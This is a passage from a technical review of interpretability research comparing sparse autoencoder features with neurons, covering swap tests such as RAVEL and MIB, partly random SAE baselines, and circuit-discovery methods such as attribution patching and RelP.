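Selecting features is harder in larger dictionaries because the amount of training data stays the same. If a dictionary has one feature per continent and the cities are spread evenly, each feature is active in roughly 2,300 of the 7,000 examples. If it has one per country, each is active in about 90. A larger dictionary could score lower because the mask is trained on too few examples of each narrow feature, even if the features are good.

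Individual SAEs score about 15 points below the 87% that DAS and a mask reach together. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested scored 70.6%. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE for the same layer, each with 73,728 features and 160 of them active. These scored 72.0% and 72.2%. The three scores are close even though the SAEs came from different teams and used different sparsity rules.

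**Sparsity.** Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores improve when more features are active, and that the best scores come with more than 400 active features, above the usual target of 20 to 200. Their explanation is that a tight limit forces the SAE to merge several concepts into one feature, as in the example where a dictionary uses one fewer active feature by merging France with Europe. Raising the limit far enough would allow every entry of the code to be active, as neurons already are.

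**Training method.** The standard ReLU design did worse on RAVEL than every other design, and Matryoshka SAEs did best, at least with 40 to 200 active features. A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in a fixed order and has to rebuild the vector several times, using only the first $m$ features each time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is a short list of sizes, the largest being the whole dictionary, and a separate rule keeps the code sparse. Suppose Europe is among the early features and France among the later ones. If the Europe feature stayed off for Paris, the early features would have to reconstruct Paris without its continent, and the loss would go up. The loss therefore discourages absorption, but overall reconstruction is slightly worse. The advantage often disappeared when more than 200 features were active.

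Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most designs, larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The same trend appeared in Gemma Scope between 16,000 and one million features, even as reconstruction and the descriptions of individual features improved.

Apart from absorption, their argument about size relies mostly on two tests that delete features instead of swapping them. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that relies on both profession and gender, deletes the features linked to gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Neither test involves the language model's own answers,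 so even if both worked perfectly, they would be indirect evidence about the variables the model uses.

Every SAE in the size comparison also had the same 500 million training tokens. That is about 122,000 tokens per feature for the smallest dictionaries and 7,600 for the largest, so the large ones may have needed more training. Many scores had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues measured this only on the 16,000-feature SAEs.

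### Readable features and useful features

Individual SAE features are often easier to describe when fewer are active, but they are easier to swap cleanly when more are active. An SAE chosen for its readable features may therefore be a poor choice for locating a variable.

Steering results show a similar gap. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. Every SAE had about 16,000 features, so the study doesn't test the effect of dictionary size. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could describe its features and on how well those features steered the text of the model the SAE was trained on.

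The rank correlation between SAEs' scores for feature readability and for steering was 0.30. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the more readable features was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features. It was slightly negative among those with about 520 or 820, but close enough to zero to be due to chance.

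Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 53% over Arad and colleagues' selection method, and the correlation between readability and steering fell to about zero. Steering is a weaker test than a swap, but the result is another reason not to take a clear description as evidence that the model uses a feature.

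### How reliable the scores are

Chanin's audit casts doubt on some of the evidence about dictionary size. On synthetic data with known true features, a perfect dictionary built by hand scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training. The claim that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well therefore depends mainly on the absorption results, which the audit didn't cover.

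The Disentangle score from RAVEL did better. It varies so little between evaluations of the same SAE that a gap of 0.4 points between two single runs is enough to rule out noise in the evaluation. The threshold comes from

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over Chanin's five runs, about 0.1 points here, and $t_{0.025,4}$ is the usual multiplier for a 95% test with five measurements.

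Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three training seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four versions more reliably than chance. The Disentangle score was one of the seven, but the Cause score was not. A different version had the best Cause score for each seed, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked the best one more or less at random.

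The 0.4-point threshold covers only noise from re-evaluating the same SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.9 points across three seeds for their BatchTopK SAE. A difference of two or three points between SAEs from single training runs is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better.

Chanin couldn't check the RAVEL score against known true features, because the test needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows. The audit therefore shows that the score is repeatable, but not that a high score means the dictionary has found the variables the model uses.

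### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues approached that question by building SAEs that can't learn properly and seeing whether the scores drop. They used the BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs, among others, and made three crippled versions of each:

- The Frozen Decoder version gives every feature a random direction that never changes. Only the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder version fixes the patterns that activate the features at random. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions.
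- The Soft-Frozen Decoder version starts with random directions and lets them move, but never further than a cosine of 0.8 from where they began.

All three were trained on the same 500 million tokens as the fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues then scored them on causal editing, their name for SAEBench's version of the RAVEL test. Their headline result is that a partly random SAE scored 0.73 and a fully trained one 0.72. The 0.73 is for the Soft-Frozen version, while the Frozen Decoder scored only 0.56 and the Frozen Encoder 0.64.

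The table gives the BatchTopK results at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The second column gives the length of the part of each direction that training can choose, where the whole direction has length 1.

| Limit on the feature directions | Part that training can choose | Explained variance | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at random | 0 | 43% | 56% |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 with the start | 0.31 | 69% | 68% |
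| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 71% |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 73% |
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 72% |

An edit that changes nothing scores about 50% on this test, completely random directions score about 56%, and the trained SAE scores about 72%. So learning the directions matters, but a small amount of learning brings most of the benefit.

The 73% and 72% results are also too imprecise to show that the two versions match. With three seeds per version and standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, the true difference could be as large as about 10 points in either direction.

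Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen version can't have found meaningful features. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given concept is less than $10^{-315}$. This rules out a feature that matches the concept exactly, but a swap doesn't need one. Training can tilt a random direction until it has a cosine of about 0.6 with the continent direction. The rest of the feature still points in a random direction, which in a space this large typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with any other particular direction, such as the one for language. Swapping that feature would change the continent a good deal and the language hardly at all.

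The result undermines the inference from a good score to the claim that the SAE has discovered the model's own concepts, one per feature. The mask learns from the outcomes of swaps, so it can assemble a working set from directions that only partly align with the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues had noted a similar weakness, since changing a few key features may change the model's answer even when the concept is spread over many more. The swaps can still be meaningful, because when the mask finds a set of Soft-Frozen features that changes the continent and little else, that set does carry the continent.

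This also helps explain why neurons are a hard baseline to beat. Nobody chose neuron directions to match concepts either, yet in MIB a mask over neurons scores higher than a mask over SAE features. If nearly random directions can match trained ones, the mask may be mostly responsible for locating a variable. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the three deliberately weakened versions alongside it. For swap tests, a mask over neurons in the same experiment would be just as useful.

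Their experiments with synthetic data also suggest that an SAE can explain much of the variance without recovering most of the true directions. Each synthetic vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which were much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones. If real SAEs behave this way, a dictionary trained on general text is more likely to have a good feature for Europe than for a country that the text seldom mentions.

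TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained version. The synthetic directions were also active independently of each other, unlike countries and continents.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the swap test at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Every dictionary, trained or random, scored between 48% and 53%, so the random ones matched the trained ones only because none of them separated anything. In Gemma, the facts about an entity may have left its last token by layer 19. That explanation is less convincing for Llama 3, since layer 16 was the best layer for DAS in the closely related Llama 2 7B. Running DAS at both places would show whether the facts were still there for an SAE to find.

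## Sparse autoencoder features and neurons as parts of circuits

RAVEL and MIB's city questions test for one variable in one activation vector, but a model's answer usually depends on many parts in many layers. Some researchers try to find the whole circuit, which is the set of internal parts that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. In 2024, SAE features looked like much better parts for building circuits than neurons did. By 2026, researchers had found that much of this advantage depended on which neurons the features were compared with.

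### Circuits and faithfulness

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) summarises the well-studied circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The circuit consists of attention heads, the units of an attention block that each move information between tokens in their own way. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use this information to keep the "name mover" heads from attending to the repeated name, so the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

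The parts of a circuit, or nodes, can also be MLP neurons or SAE features at particular tokens. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model with every node outside it fixed at its average value over a dataset. This removes whatever those nodes carry about the particular prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

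Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", averaged over prompts. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average value. Suppose $m$ is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 with every node at its average, and 1.6 when only the circuit varies with the prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is then $1.4/2.8$, or 50%.

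A companion measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. It should be close to zero, because if the rest of the model can still do the task, the circuit is missing something.

Neither measure shows whether a node keeps different variables separate. A feature for "France in Europe" would be a good node in a circuit that answers continent questions, even though swapping it changes the country as well as the continent. A good circuit reaches high faithfulness with few nodes, since the whole model is trivially 100% faithful.

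### Scoring every node

The direct way to score a node is to swap it alone. For a prompt $x$, such as "The teacher", and a second prompt $x'$, "The teachers", the node's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

where $a$ is the node's value on $x$ and $a'$ its value on $x'$. This is too slow for SAE features. Gemma Scope has more than a million features for the attention blocks, MLP blocks and residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and each one would need its own run at each token.

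Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in each node's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ responds to that node:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate as the node's value goes from $a$ to $a'$, which can be badly wrong. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with a node's value up to 1 and then stays flat, and the node's value goes from 3 to 0. The true effect is $-1$, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 3 is zero.

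A more careful version, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')}$$

With $N = 10$, the points in the example are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at four of them and 0 at the other six, so the estimate is $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$, which is close to the true effect.

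Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this version with ten points. They found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. To build a circuit, they averaged each node's score over many pairs of prompts and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They scored the connections between nodes similarly.

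Marks and colleagues also treat the SAE's reconstruction error as a node, with one error node for each token at each place with an SAE. They score these nodes the same way as features and include those with high enough scores in the circuit.

### The case for SAE features

Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement. They paired each prompt with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and its partner is "The secretary near the cars". The prompts have four sentence structures, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb. Marks and colleagues ran the method on Pythia-70M, with SAEs they trained themselves, and on Gemma 2 2B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For comparison, they used the same procedure to build circuits from neurons.

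| Model | SAE features and errors that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

These figures leave out the first third of each circuit because early nodes mostly handle particular words, and the test prompts contain different words from the prompts used to find the circuit.

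Counting nodes favors SAEs because of the error nodes. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an error node carries 2,304 numbers but counts as one node, just like a feature, which carries one number. In the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activation vectors. They also measured circuits without any error nodes. Removing the residual stream's errors severely damaged the model and lowered the highest faithfulness the circuits could reach, while removing only the errors for attention and MLP blocks did less harm.

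The completeness results are better evidence for the features. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the agreement behaviour, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma. The error nodes can't explain this difference, because all of them were left in place when the features were removed.

The circuits were also readable. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues inspected a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M. Some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and carry the noun's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase from token to token. Nobody had to propose these steps in advance. But the 86-node circuit and the corresponding 223-node Gemma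 circuit each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to edit a classifier trained to predict professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read the features in the classifier's circuit and deleted those unrelated to profession. This works only if people can tell what the features mean, and crowdworkers rated Pythia's SAE features as significantly easier to interpret than its neurons.

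### Supervised dictionaries for indirect objects

Makelov and colleagues are less favourable to SAEs. They built supervised dictionaries for the indirect object task, using labels for three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. They compared these dictionaries with SAEs at several places in the GPT-2 small circuit.

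Their editing test resembles a swap. For each prompt, they subtract some of the active features from the activation vector and add features from a second prompt that differs only in the attribute they want to edit. They compare the effect with that of replacing the whole vector. The procedure can pick different features for every prompt, so it is more lenient than a learned mask, which must use one set for all of them. But it picks the features that bring the vector closest to the second prompt's vector, so it could miss a feature that matters to the model but adds little length.

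The SAEs had interpretable features for the task, but they controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionaries did. Editing an attribute required changing fewer features with SAEs trained on the task's own prompts than with SAEs trained on general web text. The gap between SAEs and supervised dictionaries resembles the one between SAEs and DAS in swap tests, since supervised dictionaries have labels that SAEs lack.

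Makelov and colleagues also describe two failures of the SAEs trained on the task's prompts, and they reproduced both in toy models. In feature occlusion, an SAE learns only the stronger of two attributes at the same place, even when the difference in strength is slight. In over-splitting, an SAE splits an attribute with two values, such as the order of the names, into many features with no clear meaning. Occlusion would make a swap of the weaker attribute fail no matter which features the experimenter chose. A circuit could still be faithful, because it can include the error node that holds what the SAE left out.

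### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an attention block's output, an MLP block's output or the residual stream. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with MLP neurons as the nodes. Llama's MLP blocks compute

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h$$

where $x$ is the block's input and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The 14,336 entries of $h$ are the MLP neurons. The output $m$, which the block adds to the residual stream, has only 4,096 entries, and each of them mixes contributions from all the neurons.

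Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as adding a fixed vector, its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, scaled by its activation. A circuit made of coordinates of the MLP output $m$ could therefore need thousands of them to include a single neuron's contribution. Using integrated gradients for both, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

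They think this is because the nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron separately. The scores fit this explanation. A few MLP neurons had very large scores, so a circuit built by adding the highest-scoring components first soon contained most of the effect. High scores for output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

SAE features still had a small lead at this point, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method. They replaced integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, with RelP. RelP holds the attention patterns, normalisation factors and SiLU gates fixed at their values on the current prompt. This makes the computation close to linear, so one backward pass gives a good estimate, whereas integrated gradients had needed ten.

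The product in the MLP formula needs a correction. If two factors that both depend on the input have values 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$, twice the product. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the scores again add up to the quantity they should explain.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP slightly improved the scores for SAEs on MLP outputs but not those for residual stream SAEs. Arora and colleagues conclude from these results that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features.

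They also tried RelP on MIB's circuit track, which scores circuits by how far their faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. RelP averaged 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the best existing method, while random choices scored 0.74. RelP is therefore a good method generally, but its large advantage for MLP neurons doesn't extend to the whole attention heads and MLP blocks tested there. The track doesn't include SAE features, so it can't be used to compare them with neurons.

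The change of model doesn't explain why the conclusion changed. Arora and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models in the earlier comparison, although they describe MLP neurons in that model as approaching the SAEs' performance. Going from 16,000 to 65,000 features barely changed the size of the SAE circuits. MLP output coordinates still gave circuits about 100 times larger than MLP neurons did. The 2024 comparison was therefore right about the neurons it tested, but it left out the ones most likely to do well.

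The evidence covers a narrow behaviour. Arora and colleagues built each circuit from 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others, and the prompts in each pair differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. The circuits of MLP neurons leave the attention blocks running as usual, so 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. This doesn't bias the comparison with circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs, which also leave attention running.

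### A circuit with an intermediate variable

Another experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to finding a variable. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out "Texas" and then its capital, "Austin". The researchers traced 257 MLP neurons with high scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

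They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between $-4$ and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the group represents the state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

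This is steering and not a swap, because the experimenters chose the constant for each group. Suppressing the Texas group shows only that the answer depends on those neurons. In a swap, the experimenters would copy the neurons' values from a question about a city in another state, such as Oakland, and check that the answer becomes "Sacramento". They would also need an Isolation check, with base prompts whose answers don't depend on the state.

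### What individual MLP neurons do

Several studies from late 2026 argue that MLP neurons are easier to understand than researchers had believed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John".

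A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron shows why a readable neuron may not hold a variable. Its output is the same whether the question is about software or the Bible, so it holds neither the name of a program nor the author of a book. Copying its value from one prompt to another could make "John" more or less likely regardless of the question. When many neurons hold a fact together, an experimenter would still have to find the right set, as with SAE features.

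Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. According to the essay, many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

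In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a more direct causal test. They deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons, then simulated the neurons' strong activations from the descriptions. After a neuron was deleted, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test links a description to an effect on the model, which a list of activating texts doesn't do.

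Those figures come from one model. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that, on each token, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A description of everything a model does on one token would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it were easy to describe.

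### Which neurons each comparison tested

These findings are about MLP neurons, while the swap tests in RAVEL, GPT-2 small and MIB used coordinates of the residual stream.

| Study | What it calls a neuron | Test | Neurons against SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A residual stream coordinate | Swap | Neurons ahead by 3 to 4 points |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | A residual stream coordinate | Swap | About level with the best of four SAEs |
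| Mueller and colleagues | A residual stream coordinate | Swap | Neurons ahead by 7 points |
| Marks and colleagues | A coordinate of the residual stream or of a block's output | Circuit | About 15 to 100 times as many neurons needed |
| Arora and colleagues | An MLP neuron | Circuit | About level with SAEs on MLP outputs |

The 2026 results give no reason to expect residual stream coordinates to mean anything, and don't explain why masks over those coordinates beat masks over SAE features in MIB.

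MIB and the 2024 circuit comparison both tested Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with opposite results. The tests differ in that a circuit scores worse if it needs more nodes, while a mask can select any number of neurons without penalty. The neuron mask for "country" in GPT-2 small, for example, swapped 89% of the neurons. SAE features may therefore produce an effect with far fewer units than neurons do, and still be worse at changing one variable while leaving others alone.

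The tests also treat the SAE's error differently. A circuit can include the error node whenever the error matters, so information the SAE loses can still reach the output, whereas MIB's swap always leaves the error at its base value.

MIB doesn't show how well MLP neurons hold a variable. Testing them would take a different experiment, because the neurons in one MLP block carry only what that block adds to the residual stream. If several MLP blocks each add part of a city's continent, a swap has to change neurons in all of them. If attention blocks add some of it directly, a swap of MLP neurons could leave that part unchanged. A fair comparison would train one mask over the MLP neurons at the city's token in every layer up to a chosen one, and another over the features of SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLP blocks. Both masks would then cover the same information, and the experimenter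 could compare how many units each one needs and how cleanly it changes the continent.
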